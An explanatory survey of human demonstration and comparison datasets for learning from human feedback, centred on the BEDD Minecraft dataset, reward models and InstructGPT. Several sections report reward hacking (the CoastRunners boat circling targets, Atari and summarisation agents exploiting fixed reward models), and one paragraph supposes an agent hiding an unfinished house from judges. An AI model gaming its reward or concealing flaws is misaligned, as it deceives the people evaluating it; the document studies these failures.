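# Human demonstration and comparison datasets for learning from human feedback: collection, quality and use in evaluating methods

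## What demonstration and comparison datasets are for

Learning from human feedback means training an AI system on signals from people instead of a score that a program computes. Most of these signals are demonstrations or comparisons. A *demonstration* is a record of a person doing the task, and a *comparison* is a person's judgement of which of two attempts at the same task is better. Researchers collect large sets of both for open-ended tasks, where people can judge success but no simple program can score it.

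One such task comes from Minecraft, a video game in which players dig up blocks and build with them. An agent, the program that plays the game, starts in a village and must build a house in the style of those around it without damaging the village. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) provides demonstrations and comparisons for this task and three others from BASALT, a set of Minecraft tasks used in competitions in 2021 and 2022.

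The usual way to train a game-playing agent is reinforcement learning. The agent acts, a program returns a number called the reward, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. Someone has to write that program, which for the village house would mean specifying in code what makes a roof match its neighbours, whether a trampled wheat field counts as damage, and what to do about a handsome house that blocks someone's front door. Milani and colleagues point out that the designer has to list the possible outcomes and constraints in advance, and that rewards written this way often miss what the designer meant. Crude substitutes are easy to find, such as the number of right mouse clicks, which in their recordings roughly tracks the number of blocks a player places. A house takes about 180 clicks. But an agent rewarded for clicks could score very well by piling up dirt in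 a field, and they advise against training on such counts because agents can easily exploit them.

The best-known case of this failure is in OpenAI's post *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people think the goal of the game is to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that these points would reflect progress in the race. Instead, the agent went to an isolated lagoon and circled there, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20 percent more than human players, even though it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track.

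OpenAI suggested three remedies, two of which rely on data from people. The first was to train the agent to imitate people, since nearly all of them try to finish the course. The second was to add human judgement, a very small amount of which might have been enough to stop the circling. The third was to train on many similar games and infer from them a common-sense reward for this one. The post reports no experiments testing these ideas. In *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022) describe the underlying mistake as treating the reward function as a definition of the best behaviour in every situation, when it is only a possibly flawed piece of evidence about what designers want. Demonstrations and comparisons also provide evidence about what designers want, and they have their own flaws.

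### Demonstrations and behavioural cloning

A *policy* is the rule a trained system uses to choose its next action. In Minecraft, the policy receives the screen image and returns key presses and mouse movements. In a language model, it receives the text so far and returns the next token, which is a word or part of one. Some demonstrations record what the person saw and did at each step, while others contain only the finished work, such as a written answer to a question. The difference hardly matters for text, because an answer is already a sequence of tokens, but a picture of a finished house in Minecraft leaves out all the key presses that produced it.

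The simplest way to use step-by-step demonstrations is *behavioural cloning*, which trains the policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each recorded situation. If $D$ is the set of recorded pairs of a situation $s$ and an action $a$, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that a policy with parameters $\theta$ gives to that action, then training looks for the parameters that maximise

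$$\sum_{(s,a)\in D} \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

The loss on each step is the negative log of the probability that the policy gives the recorded action, so it is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. Training therefore corrects the policy most where it gave a very low probability to what the person did. This loss is attractive because it doesn't require a reward.

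This objective also causes problems. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) list several for language models in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, and they carry over to games. The objective treats important and trivial errors alike, so making up a fact and picking a different synonym both count only as departures from the recorded text. It pulls the policy towards every demonstration, including the bad ones. And once the policy runs on its own, it has to act in situations that its earlier actions produced. One clumsy move in the village can lead to a view that no demonstrator recorded, and the training data offer no guidance on what to do next.

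A demonstrator also has to know how to do the task, and *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) observes that a policy trained only by imitation cannot become much better than the demonstrator. For some tasks, nobody can give a demonstration. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of controlling a robot with many joints and a body quite unlike a human's.

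### Comparisons and reward models

Making a comparison is easier than giving a demonstration because the *annotator*, the person who judges, only has to recognise the better attempt. The main alternative to a comparison is a *rating*, a score for a single attempt on a fixed scale, such as one to seven. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because they found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores.

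Neither kind of judgement can directly replace a programmed reward, because an agent may need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, and paying people to watch it all would be too expensive. Researchers instead train a second system, called a *reward model*, on a modest number of comparisons so that it gives higher scores to the attempts people prefer. It can then score as many new attempts as training requires.

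To get from choices to scores, researchers use the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Give each attempt a score $r$, and suppose that the chance of an annotator picking an attempt is proportional to $e^{r}$. Then the chance of picking A over B is $e^{r(A)}/(e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)})$, and dividing top and bottom by $e^{r(A)}$ gives

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-(r(A)-r(B))\big)}.$$

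If the reward model scores one response 1 point higher than another, the predicted chance that an annotator prefers the higher-scored response is 73%. Elo ratings in chess similarly convert the difference between two players' ratings into the chance that one beats the other. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. If an annotator picked A but the model had scored B higher, training raises A's score and lowers B's.

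For video clips, Christiano and colleagues defined $r(A)$ as the sum of the rewards at each moment of the clip, which lets the reward model score single moments even though people only judged whole clips. The original formula implies that annotators almost never err when the gap in reward is large. Real people sometimes press the wrong button, so the researchers modified the formula to assume a 10% chance that any given answer was random.

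The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding five points to every attempt's score would not change the probabilities. This means the scores have no natural zero, and Stiennon and colleagues had to set one by shifting their reward model so that human-written summaries averaged zero. Comparisons alone therefore cannot show whether any of the attempts were good.

### Early history, 2017 to 2022

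Christiano and colleagues trained agents on simulated robot tasks and Atari games by having people compare pairs of clips one or two seconds long. Each comparison usually took three to five seconds, and people judged less than 1% of what the agent did. On the robot tasks, 700 comparisons gave results close to those from training on the true reward. Another 900 quick judgements, collected in under an hour, taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a behaviour for which it is unclear how to write a reward. A year later, Ibarz and colleagues combined demonstrations with comparisons in nine Atari games. The policy first learned to imitate an expert, then improved using a reward model. In two of the games, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, comparisons alone produced no progress, because an agent that explores at random rarely does anything worth preferring. Demonstrations typically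 halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. However, most of these experiments used a program that simulated the annotator from the game's score, and in three games real annotators gave clearly worse results.

Stiennon and colleagues then applied the method to language, collecting and releasing 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries of their smaller model, trained on this feedback, to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times its size trained only to imitate human-written summaries. They could not afford to collect an equal amount of high-quality demonstrations, so the result does not show which kind of data improves a model more for the same money. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the whole sequence to OpenAI's GPT-3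 and called the result InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote answers to some 13,000 prompts. For about 33,000 prompts, they ranked four to nine model outputs at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

Models now supply much of the feedback that people used to give. In *Preference Data*, a textbook chapter that describes the field as of 2026, Lambert writes that human data is still used for comparisons, prompts, and tasks at the edge of what models can do. The developers of the latest models have not disclosed how they divide comparisons between people and machines.

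### Training a policy, training a reward model, judging finished methods

These datasets serve three purposes, and data that suit one can be poor for another. Cloning a policy requires skilled demonstrations because the policy copies whatever is in them. In Ibarz and colleagues' experiments with the racing game Enduro, the expert played relatively badly, and adding the demonstrations made the agent worse.

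A reward model learns to tell good attempts from bad ones, so its training data needs both. The preferred answers in a comparison dataset therefore can't be assumed to be good demonstrations. Lambert notes that a preferred answer is only better than the alternatives shown, and that every answer to a prompt may be wrong. A model can still learn from a comparison between two wrong answers, but a policy trained to imitate the preferred one would learn a mistake.

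Turning demonstrations into comparisons has its own risks. In some runs, Ibarz and colleagues generated extra comparisons automatically by marking the human's clip as better than the agent's. This helped in games that demand exploration but hurt in Breakout, where the human players had not learned to tunnel behind the wall. A team in the 2021 BASALT competition used only automatic labels, which ranked human clips above agent clips, agent clips above random play, and later clips above earlier ones. According to Shah and colleagues, the resulting reward model predicted these labels with over 80% accuracy on all four tasks, but training against it brought no visible improvement, and the team submitted a policy trained by imitation alone. A likely reason for the lack of improvement is that the clips in each pair were easy to tell apart by features that had little to do with the task. The team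 never tried human judgements, so the result is stronger evidence against its automatic labels than against comparisons in general.

It also matters when comparisons are collected, because a reward model is reliable only for attempts that resemble those it was trained on, and the policy keeps changing. When Christiano and colleagues gathered comparisons only at the start of training, their agent for the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without ever scoring any, and repeated the same rally endlessly. Ibarz and colleagues trained new agents against frozen reward models from successful runs. In three of the nine games, the agents exploited flaws in the reward model, raising its scores while the real game score collapsed. Stiennon and colleagues optimised a summarising policy increasingly strongly against one fixed reward model. They found that people's preference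 for its summaries first rose, then fell, until the summaries that the model scored highest tended to be the ones people liked less.

This is the same problem as in the boat race, but with a learned reward instead of a programmed one. The Atari work dealt with it by continuing to collect comparisons on the agent's current behaviour, so that annotators could mark down each new exploit as it appeared. Lambert also lists the need for comparisons on the outputs of the model in training as one of the two main difficulties with such data today. This is a problem for published datasets because their attempts come from systems that existed when the data was collected.

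To judge a finished method, a person has to see the whole attempt, because a clip of one or two seconds cannot show whether the agent put a roof on the house. Milani and colleagues therefore keep two separate datasets, one of demonstrations for training and one of comparisons in which people watched videos of finished agents. A researcher could train a reward model on the comparisons, but they cover only a fixed set of agents, and a new policy will make mistakes that those agents did not. The comparisons would also no longer be an independent test of a method trained on them.

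The instructions to annotators may have to change too. Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. An annotator comparing two answers to a dangerous request could therefore correctly prefer one during training and the other during evaluation. The researchers also took their test prompts from customers whose data was not used in training, and hired a second group of annotators who had not worked on the training data. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did. That is some evidence that the model had not just been fitted to the tastes of the 40 people in the first group, though both groups came through the same hiring firms.

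## Choosing the tasks and the kind of feedback

A task suits a shared dataset of human feedback when people can tell good attempts from bad ones, a program can't easily do so, and an agent needs information from people to succeed. The last condition is easy to overlook, because researchers often test feedback methods in environments where an agent can do well without being told the goal. Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) give two examples in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*. In many Atari games, an agent gets stuck or dies unless it plays properly. An agent rewarded only for curiosity, or reaching situations it has not met before, therefore has to stay alive and make progress, which earns it a high score. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, an agent that received the same fixed reward at every step reached about a third of an expert's score, because survival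 correlates with a high score. A feedback method could do equally well in these environments without learning anything from people.

Milani and colleagues note that Minecraft, unlike Atari games, does not end when a player wanders off to dig a hole. They hold that an agent needs human feedback or data both to identify the BASALT tasks and to complete them. The 2022 competition supports a slightly weaker claim. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports that the winning team, GoUp, wrote scripts for putting up pillars, walls and doors, and trained image detectors on nearly 26,000 labelled pictures to find caves, animals and flat ground. The agent depended on human knowledge, but much of that knowledge came from programmers who wrote down what to do.

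### The four BASALT tasks

Each task consists of a short English description and a Minecraft world without a reward. People judging the 2022 agents watched two videos, answered factual questions about what each player had achieved, and then compared the players on several qualities. This roughly separates questions of fact from questions of taste, though some of the comparative questions also have factual answers.

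In FindCave, the agent starts on a plain and has three minutes to find a natural cave. It may not dig down from the surface, and it must end the episode once inside. Whether a player entered a cave and which player got there first are questions of fact. The other questions concerned skill more than taste, such as how well each player searched unfamiliar ground and whether it noticed possible caves that came into view.

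MakeWaterfall is split more evenly between what judges can check and what depends on taste. The agent starts in steep hills with a water bucket and has five minutes to build a beautiful waterfall, move to a good viewpoint and take a picture. Minecraft has no camera, so the picture is whatever the agent is looking at when it ends the episode. Judges can check whether the player made a waterfall and whether it is in view at the end, but the choice of location and the quality of the picture are matters of taste. GoUp's agent came fairly close to the human players in how often it made a waterfall but did poorly on location and picture, which a pass-or-fail test would not have shown.

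CreateVillageAnimalPen is mostly factual. The agent starts in or near a village with fences, gates and food that attracts animals. It has five minutes to build a pen next to a house and get at least two animals of the same kind into it. Judges checked six things:

- whether the player had harmed the village, for example by taking animals from existing pens
- whether the pen was closed
- whether it held at least two animals of one kind
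- whether it held only one kind
- whether it had a gate
- whether it stood next to a house

People rely on taste mainly when deciding which pen has the better location. A program with access to the game's internal records could probably answer most of the six questions, so a programmed reward is easiest to imagine for this task.

Judging BuildVillageHouse is mostly a matter of taste. The agent has twelve minutes and building materials for several types of village. It must choose an appropriate place for the house, match the local style, avoid harming the village, and then turn around slowly so that all the walls and the roof are visible. The only purely factual question for judges was about harm to the village. They also compared the houses on location, resemblance to a house, stray blocks, choice of blocks, match with the village and looks. Judges can partly check the choice of blocks by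 looking at the neighbouring houses. Style is harder to check, because the organisers told participants that they were more interested in slight deviations than in exact copies.

Attempts at tasks with many checkable facts were not easier to tell apart. Milani and colleagues report that judges declared a draw in 44% of comparisons for both the pen and the house, against 28% for the cave and 31% for the waterfall. The organisers inferred from this that the agents' attempts at the pen and the house looked more alike. In 2021, all submissions for the house had scored about the same. A task that every current agent fails in the same way may be a fine goal for research, but researchers learn little about which method is better by having judges compare attempts at it.

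### The fifth task

The lack of a reward also made it hard for participants to tell whether a change had improved their agent. Shah and colleagues suspect that this helped keep the number of participants down in 2021. The public leaderboard was little help, because it used too few judgements to rank agents reliably.

For 2022, the organisers added an introductory task with a programmed reward, ObtainDiamondShovel. The agent earns points for each new stage it reaches in the chain of items leading to a diamond shovel, and 2,048 for the shovel itself. Participants can therefore test their code and get a score without anyone watching a video. Submissions rose from 271 to 504, which the organisers attribute partly to the new task. But the number of teams that beat the baseline rose only from 10 to 11, so most of the extra interest probably came from less experienced teams.

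BEDD keeps the shovel task for quick testing, and Milani and colleagues suggest that it may also help develop reward models. A researcher could train a reward model on human feedback and compare its scores with the true reward. Success would not show that the same method can learn a village's style, because the shovel is a goal that a program can score.

### What each kind of feedback can teach

Demonstrations and comparisons carry different information, which a small example makes clear. Suppose the value of a house is $sm - pd$, where $m$ is how well it matches the village, $d$ is the number of village blocks the builder damaged, and $s$ and $p$ are unknown positive weights. House A has a match of 3 and one damaged block. House B has a match of 1 and no damage. If an annotator correctly prefers B, then

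$$s \geq 3s - p, \quad\text{so}\quad p \geq 2s.$$

The penalty for one damaged block must be at least as large as the reward for two points of match. A demonstrator who builds a perfectly matched house and damages nothing gives the agent a good example to copy. But that house would be the best one for any positive $s$ and $p$, so the agent can't learn from it how much damage a better match would justify.

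*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats all feedback as inequalities of this sort and measures the range of reward weights that satisfy them. With five pieces of feedback of each kind, demonstrations narrowed this range the most. Each step of a demonstration implies that the chosen action was at least as good as every alternative, while a comparison gives only one inequality. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed the range the most because they can rank any two attempts, including two bad ones. This analysis assumes that people make no mistakes and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. It also doesn't account for the time each piece of feedback takes, so it cannot show which kind is more informative for the time spent.

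Comparing two attempts at a task takes less effort than demonstrating it, but somebody must first produce two attempts that differ in a way the annotator can see. Comparisons also don't record the size of the difference. An annotator who would rate two answers 5 and 4 out of 5 makes the same choice as one who would rate them 5 and 1. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, argue that ratings preserve such differences better, and that comparisons tend to favour assertive or rhetorically striking answers.

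Ratings need a stable standard, however, and open-ended tasks rarely have one. Milani and colleagues ask how to score an agent that only partly completes a task, and how to keep that score consistent with other agents' scores. According to Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, almost everyone in language-model training trains on comparisons and keeps ratings as supplementary data.

Written reasons can record what a choice leaves out. BEDD's judges had to justify every choice in at least 100 characters. One preferred a player for building a house at all, but complained that it had used the wrong type of block. A vote alone would not have recorded that fault. Reasons can also reveal disagreement between people who give the same score, as sometimes happened when people evaluated chatbot answers in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025). Lambert considers written feedback richer but harder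 to collect, and says that developers seldom use it extensively. Someone also has to turn it into a training signal, and the reason a person writes down may not be what decided the choice.

A correction improves on something the agent did, as when a person pushes a robot's arm into the right position. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that corrections usually cover a few steps, while demonstrations tend to cover an entire episode. Corrections therefore suit an agent that nearly succeeds. The person must be able to spot the mistake and repair it. Like comparisons, corrections in a published dataset become less useful when the agent changes.

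Experiments that compare many kinds of feedback do not yet closely match real use. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) tested six kinds in ten simulated environments, mostly walking robots and driving. Descriptions of groups of similar situations generally worked best, though demonstrations worked best in one environment. But a program generated all the feedback from the true reward, and each description was the average reward of a cluster of situations, which hardly anyone could supply by hand. The results show what a learning algorithm can do with each kind of feedback, not how well people would provide it. Xu and colleagues cite this work in support of mixing several kinds, which may well be good advice, but these experiments did not test it on human annotators.

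### Is judging easier than doing?

The usual case for comparisons, as Lambert puts it, is that it is "far easier to judge than to generate." Judging often does require less skill. BEDD's judges needed only a basic knowledge of Minecraft, while its demonstrators were experienced players. But the claim does not hold for the time required on three of the four BASALT tasks.

| Task | Average time to demonstrate | Average time to judge a pair |
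|---|---:|---:|
| FindCave | 60 s | 300 s |
| MakeWaterfall | 84 s | 296 s |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | 119 s | 320 s |
| BuildVillageHouse | 391 s | 375 s |

Some of this gap comes from the procedure. Judges watched two videos, filled in a form and wrote a reason, and the time they took varied widely. Asking only for a choice would have been quicker. But a judge who doesn't skip ahead still has to watch both attempts, which takes as long as the players took to make them. When a task takes a skilled person a minute, recording another demonstration may well be faster than judging another pair.

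The "generation-verification gap" is the idea that language models check outputs better than they produce them. *The Future of Facts* (2026) points out that researchers use the term for several distinct phenomena. With facts, recognising a name on a list is easier than recalling it. Aesthetic work has no objective measure against which to check the judge. A gap in one area is therefore weak evidence for a gap in another.

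Long answers are hard to judge well because readers rely on surface features. In *Plausibility as Failure*, evaluators tended to treat an answer's density and number of references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible or relevant. This finding does not show how often they picked the worse answer. Checking an answer properly would mean opening every reference, which could take as long as writing the answer. Technical work poses a similar problem, because a program can look tidy but fail on a rare input, and an annotator who could not have written it may not notice.

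Deceptive outputs are probably the worst case, since the features that a judge relies on then make worse outputs look better. This can happen without anyone intending it. Training on comparisons rewards whatever wins them, so an agent could learn to keep the unfinished side of a house out of view. The slow turn at the end of BuildVillageHouse is a partial safeguard, because it shows all the walls and the roof on the video. Researchers can avoid the problem altogether where code can check a requirement. Lambert gives the example of asking a language model to describe the ocean in lowercase letters, then asking again without that condition. A program can check which answer is in lowercase and mark it as the better one.

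### Commissioned and found data

Researchers can pay people to make new recordings, or they can gather existing ones. Milani and colleagues compare BEDD with MineDojo, a Minecraft benchmark from 2022 with a very large dataset scraped from the internet. BEDD's 361 hours of demonstrations come from experienced players who did a stated task in the same version of the game with the same settings. Many of MineDojo's videos contain streamers' overlays, footage that isn't Minecraft, altered textures or modified versions of the game, and earlier researchers had to filter out such material before training. Online videos also usually lack a record of the player's key presses, which behavioural cloning needs.

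This judgement comes from BEDD's own paper, which grants that the diversity of scraped videos may help in some settings. An agent trained on many people's worlds may cope better with an unfamiliar one, and no research group could afford to commission as much footage as the internet already holds. Paying for data doesn't guarantee that it is usable. Lambert says a typical contract for language-model data costs about $500,000, and much of the first batches is thrown out while the goals and methods are still being worked out.

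BASALT gives some support for using both found and commissioned data. In 2022, participants could start from VPT, a model that OpenAI had trained on online Minecraft videos, and train it further on the commissioned demonstrations. Milani and colleagues report that, compared with the previous year, all the agents could now find their way around the world, and differed mainly in how well they placed blocks and how coherently they acted. This fits the idea that agents can learn general skills from found data and the requirements of a particular task from commissioned data, though the competition was not a controlled experiment.

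The table below gives a starting point for choosing feedback; many projects will need more than one row.

| Feature of the task | Feedback to collect | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| A program can check the result | Programmed reward or automatic comparisons | The check covers only part of the task |
| Skilled people can do it, but an untrained agent rarely gets anywhere | Demonstrations | The policy copies people's mistakes |
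| People recognise good work that they could not produce | Comparisons | Attempts look too alike to separate |
| Someone must decide whether an attempt is good enough by itself | Ratings or factual questions | Annotators apply different standards |
| Several qualities compete, and the reason for a choice matters | Comparisons with written reasons | The reasons are hard to use in training |
| The agent nearly succeeds and fails at particular points | Corrections | They lose value when the agent changes |
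| The output is long, technical or possibly deceptive | Expert comparisons with checks of individual facts | Judging takes as long as doing the task |

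## Recording demonstrations

Researchers who need demonstrations have to recruit people, tell them what to do, record them, and store and release the recordings. Mistakes are hard to repair afterwards, because nobody can recover a key press that the software failed to log. BEDD is a good case to follow from start to finish, since Milani and colleagues published the job advertisement, the instructions and a list of known faults along with the recordings. OpenAI paid for the demonstrations, which the players recorded between April and July 2022.

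### Recruiting and paying demonstrators

BEDD's organisers hired 20 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, at $20 an hour. Three members of the BASALT team also contributed recordings. The advertisement did not require experience with Minecraft, but the contractors who had none did not stay. Those who remained had already made recordings for other Minecraft datasets, so they knew the software and were used to following written instructions.

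That earlier work was probably for VPT, OpenAI's Minecraft model, since the two job advertisements are nearly identical. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) reports that OpenAI paid contractors about $90,000 for the roughly 4,500 hours of play used for the paper's results, and about $160,000 over the whole project. Some recordings went unused because of bugs in the recorder, and others because the team abandoned the ideas they were meant for.

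BEDD's organisers set aside $10,000. At $20 an hour, all 361 hours of playing time come to $7,220. The playing time in an average recording costs 33 cents for FindCave and $2.17 for a village house. BEDD was cheap partly because it started with practised contractors and a recorder that had already been through many bug fixes. A group starting from nothing would probably pay more for each usable hour.

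Paying by the hour probably affected the recordings as well. A contractor paid per cave would have had a reason to enter the nearest hole and stop. Hourly pay avoids that incentive, but it also gives contractors little reason to be efficient.

### Writing the instructions

For each task, the contractors received a short text, a time limit and a link to an example video. Small differences in the wording of these texts could change what an agent later learned from the recordings. The text for FindCave, for example, banned digging down. Without that ban, some contractors would presumably have dug, since there is often a cave somewhere below, and a policy cloned from their recordings would have learned to dig as well.

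An agent in FindCave also has to end the episode itself, so it needs examples of stopping. But a one-minute recording contains 1,200 steps, and only the last few show the player opening the menu to leave. Behavioural cloning weights every step equally, so very little of the training signal concerns when to stop.

The instructions for the village house allowed contractors to break blocks they had misplaced, so the recordings could include mistakes and their repair. These examples are useful because a cloned policy will certainly misplace blocks. The instructions also asked for slight deviations from the existing houses. Exact copies would have been easier to imitate, but an agent trained on them might have learned to copy a neighbour's house without learning anything about style. The drawback is that variety leaves fewer examples of each design, since BEDD's 778 recordings of houses are divided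 among several kinds of village and many designs.

Other words gave less guidance. The waterfall had to be "beautiful" and the picture "scenic", but the text defined neither term, so the recordings reflect the taste of about two dozen people. The example video may have influenced them more than the adjectives did.

Time limits are also part of the instructions to demonstrators. For the 2021 competition, the hosting platform AIcrowd offered 40 to 80 demonstrations per task and warned that some ran longer than an agent would be allowed. An agent working at the pace of those players would have run out of time. In 2022, contractors and agents had the same limits. Contractors building a house also had to finish construction in the first ten of their twelve minutes, to leave time for the slow turn at the end.

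The recording software has to match the instructions. In one of OpenAI's earlier collections, described in the notes accompanying the code for *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022), OpenAI asked contractors to build a simple house in 10 to 15 minutes, but the recorder had a ten-minute timer that occasionally cut recordings short. The next version of the task told contractors about the limit. It also addressed a weakness of the models by asking contractors to spend most of their time placing blocks, because that "seems to be harder to learn".

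A published prompt may not include everything contractors knew about the task. OpenAI notes that one contractor's question could lead to a clarification that changed how another played. It considered sharing every contractor's view of the task intractable, so it published the prompts and the major clarifications.

Researchers need the original wording of the instructions because a summary can differ from it. BEDD states in one appendix that players take the picture of the waterfall by throwing a snowball, and it lists four kinds of animal for the pen. But the contractors' instructions were to take the picture by quitting the game, and they also allowed rabbits. A researcher who relied on the summary might search the recordings for snowball throws or wrongly reject a pen containing rabbits.

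### What the recorder captured

The contractors played on their own computers, using a modified version of Minecraft that recorded their play and uploaded it. OpenAI had them play in a window 720 pixels high, then reduced the images to 640 by 360 pixels to save space. The recorder disabled the options screen so that nobody could change the brightness or graphics settings, but it left on the key that displays technical information over the picture. OpenAI asked contractors not to press that key, but warns that some may have done so.

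Playing locally also avoided network delay. The 2022 rules let teams have contractors give live feedback during training over a remote connection, but AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2022* cautioned that contractors might find it particularly hard to play Minecraft well that way. Demonstrations recorded remotely would have shown people struggling with the connection.

Minecraft updates its world 20 times a second, and BEDD has one image for each update, paired with the keyboard and mouse input at that moment. The published totals are consistent with this rate:

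$$361 \text{ hours} \times 3{,}600 \text{ seconds} \times 20 \text{ per second} = 25{,}992{,}000,$$

or about 26 million pairs of an image and an action. They are divided among the tasks as follows.

| Task | Time limit | Episodes | Video files | Hours | Size |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FindCave | 3 min | 5,466 | 5,466 | 91 | 165 GB |
| MakeWaterfall | 5 min | 4,176 | 4,230 | 97 | 175 GB |
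| CreateVillageAnimalPen | 5 min | 2,708 | 2,833 | 89 | 165 GB |
| BuildVillageHouse | 12 min | 778 | 1,399 | 85 | 146 GB |
| Total | | 13,128 | 13,928 | 361 | 651 GB |

The organisers collected similar amounts of playing time for each task, perhaps by design, so there are seven times as many cave demonstrations as house demonstrations.

OpenAI's recorder could log more than images and actions. The related contractor recordings also include the player's position and inventory, running counts of events such as jumps, and a saved copy of the world from the start of each file. For the 2022 competition, OpenAI removed the information that the rules barred agents from using and said it would upload the full version later. It is sensible to record the extra information and then release a restricted version, because the extra information can help researchers check the data even if no agent may see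 it. For instance, they can tell from an inventory log whether a player ever used the fences.

*MineRL* (2019), an earlier set of more than 500 hours of Minecraft demonstrations, came in four versions, one for each combination of two resolutions and two sets of textures. Researchers could use small, simple images for quick experiments and larger ones later. BEDD has a single video format, at 640 by 360. Users can shrink the images but can't recover finer detail or see the same house with other textures.

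### The missing 240 hours

Milani and colleagues report that participants in the 2022 competition received "over 600h" of human demonstrations for the four tasks. BEDD, which came out of the same competition, has 361 hours, and neither paper explains the difference.

The smaller figure is almost certainly right. Multiplying the number of episodes by their average length of 99 seconds gives 361 hours. The file size is consistent with this, since most of the videos use about 4 megabits a second, and 361 hours at that rate take up 650 gigabytes. The organisers also do not seem to have cut down a larger set, since *Behavioral Cloning via Search in Embedded Demonstration Dataset* (2023) counts 5,466 recordings in the competition's data for FindCave, the same number as in BEDD. The budget of $10,000 would have paid for only 500 hours of play.

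The figure of 600 hours may come from a mix-up of units. OpenAI describes the competition data as around 150 gigabytes per task, or 600 gigabytes for four tasks, and someone could easily have written "hours" instead of "gigabytes". This is a guess. The better figure for the length of the dataset is 361 hours.

### Faults in the files

The recorder started a new file every five minutes. FindCave episodes were limited to three minutes, so each fit in one file. Episodes of the waterfall and pen tasks sometimes ran up to three seconds over their five-minute limit, which produced a second, almost empty file. An episode of the house task could take up to three files. BEDD has 800 more files than episodes, and 621 of these extra files come from the house task.

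These breaks matter little for cloning a policy that takes one image at a time as input. But a method that learns the order of steps in building a house must treat a file that opens on two finished walls as the middle of an episode. Counting each file as an attempt will also give the wrong number of houses.

Joining the files was difficult. Different episodes sometimes shared an identifier, and the times in the file names were not exactly five minutes apart. The Escape key alone does not mark the end of an episode, because it closes the inventory as well as opening the menu through which players quit. Some episodes also ended at exactly five minutes. Milani and colleagues could not rely on the loading screen at the start of an episode either, because a few recordings had lost their first five minutes.

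The researchers settled on a rule that assigns two files to the same episode if the earlier one is exactly five minutes long, the player did not press Escape during it while all menus were closed, and the identifiers match. They then inspected the first image of every video and found that the rule was wrong in less than 1% of cases. They published the resulting list of episodes, marking those that are incomplete because of a saving error.

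It's a good repair, but it would have been unnecessary if the recorder had given each episode a unique number and written an explicit marker at the end. Losing whole files is worse, because no rule can restore them. OpenAI warns that network errors during upload left gaps in its contractor recordings. The recorder could prevent most such losses by keeping a copy on the contractor's computer until the server confirms that every part has arrived.

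The videos also differ in how the contractors' computers compressed them. About 88% use one variant of H.264, a common video format, and most of the rest use another. People can't see the difference, but Milani and colleagues note that a training algorithm might detect it. This could matter if compression correlates with playing style. For example, if a contractor whose computer compresses video differently also builds unusual houses, a policy might learn to associate faint traces of compression with those houses. Those traces will be missing when the agent receives its images straight from the game. Milani and colleagues add that variety in the training images can also make a policy more robust, but they did not measure either effect.

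### Operating a robot

A person playing Minecraft uses the same keyboard and mouse controls as the agent will. Demonstrations for robots are harder to record because a robot's body differs from a human's. The usual solution is *teleoperation*, in which a person controls the robot from a distance while it records what it senses and does. *Cortex 2.0* (2026) describes such a set-up for warehouse work, in which software converts the operator's hand movements into gripper movements with a delay of around 10 milliseconds. The recordings contain camera images, the forces at the gripper and the robot's full state.

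All of these signals need to be synchronised. In Minecraft they already are, since each image and each action belong to a numbered update of the game. A robot's camera images and joint readings arrive separately, and if the images lag, each action is paired with a slightly earlier view of the scene. *Single-Controller Teleoperation and Multimodal Dataset Generation for a Mobile Manipulator* (2026) lists synchronisation among the main difficulties of teleoperation, along with slow and costly collection, awkward controls, and, for robots on wheels, the need to drive and handle objects at once.

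The operators are usually trained staff. *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (2026) cites earlier findings that novices move more slowly, make more errors and produce less stable demonstrations than experts. It proposes giving operators written feedback after each episode so they can improve the next one. For *RoboMIND 2.0* (2025), operators controlled two robots at once over long sessions, so they worked in rotating shifts and in a quiet place to limit fatigue. Staff then inspected the recordings for common faults.

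Equipment can also cause poor recordings. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026) argues that a badly designed control system makes operators work harder, and that this effort shows up in the data. It recommends running a pilot before collecting at scale to check that the robot can reach what it needs to, time the operators, train a small model on the data and try it on the real robot. It also recommends logging repeated corrections and the length and smoothness of each movement, since these can differ greatly between successful attempts. The advice seems sound, but the experiments on control systems covered only a few tasks and operators, and the team has not yet compared policies trained on data from different systems at the same cost.

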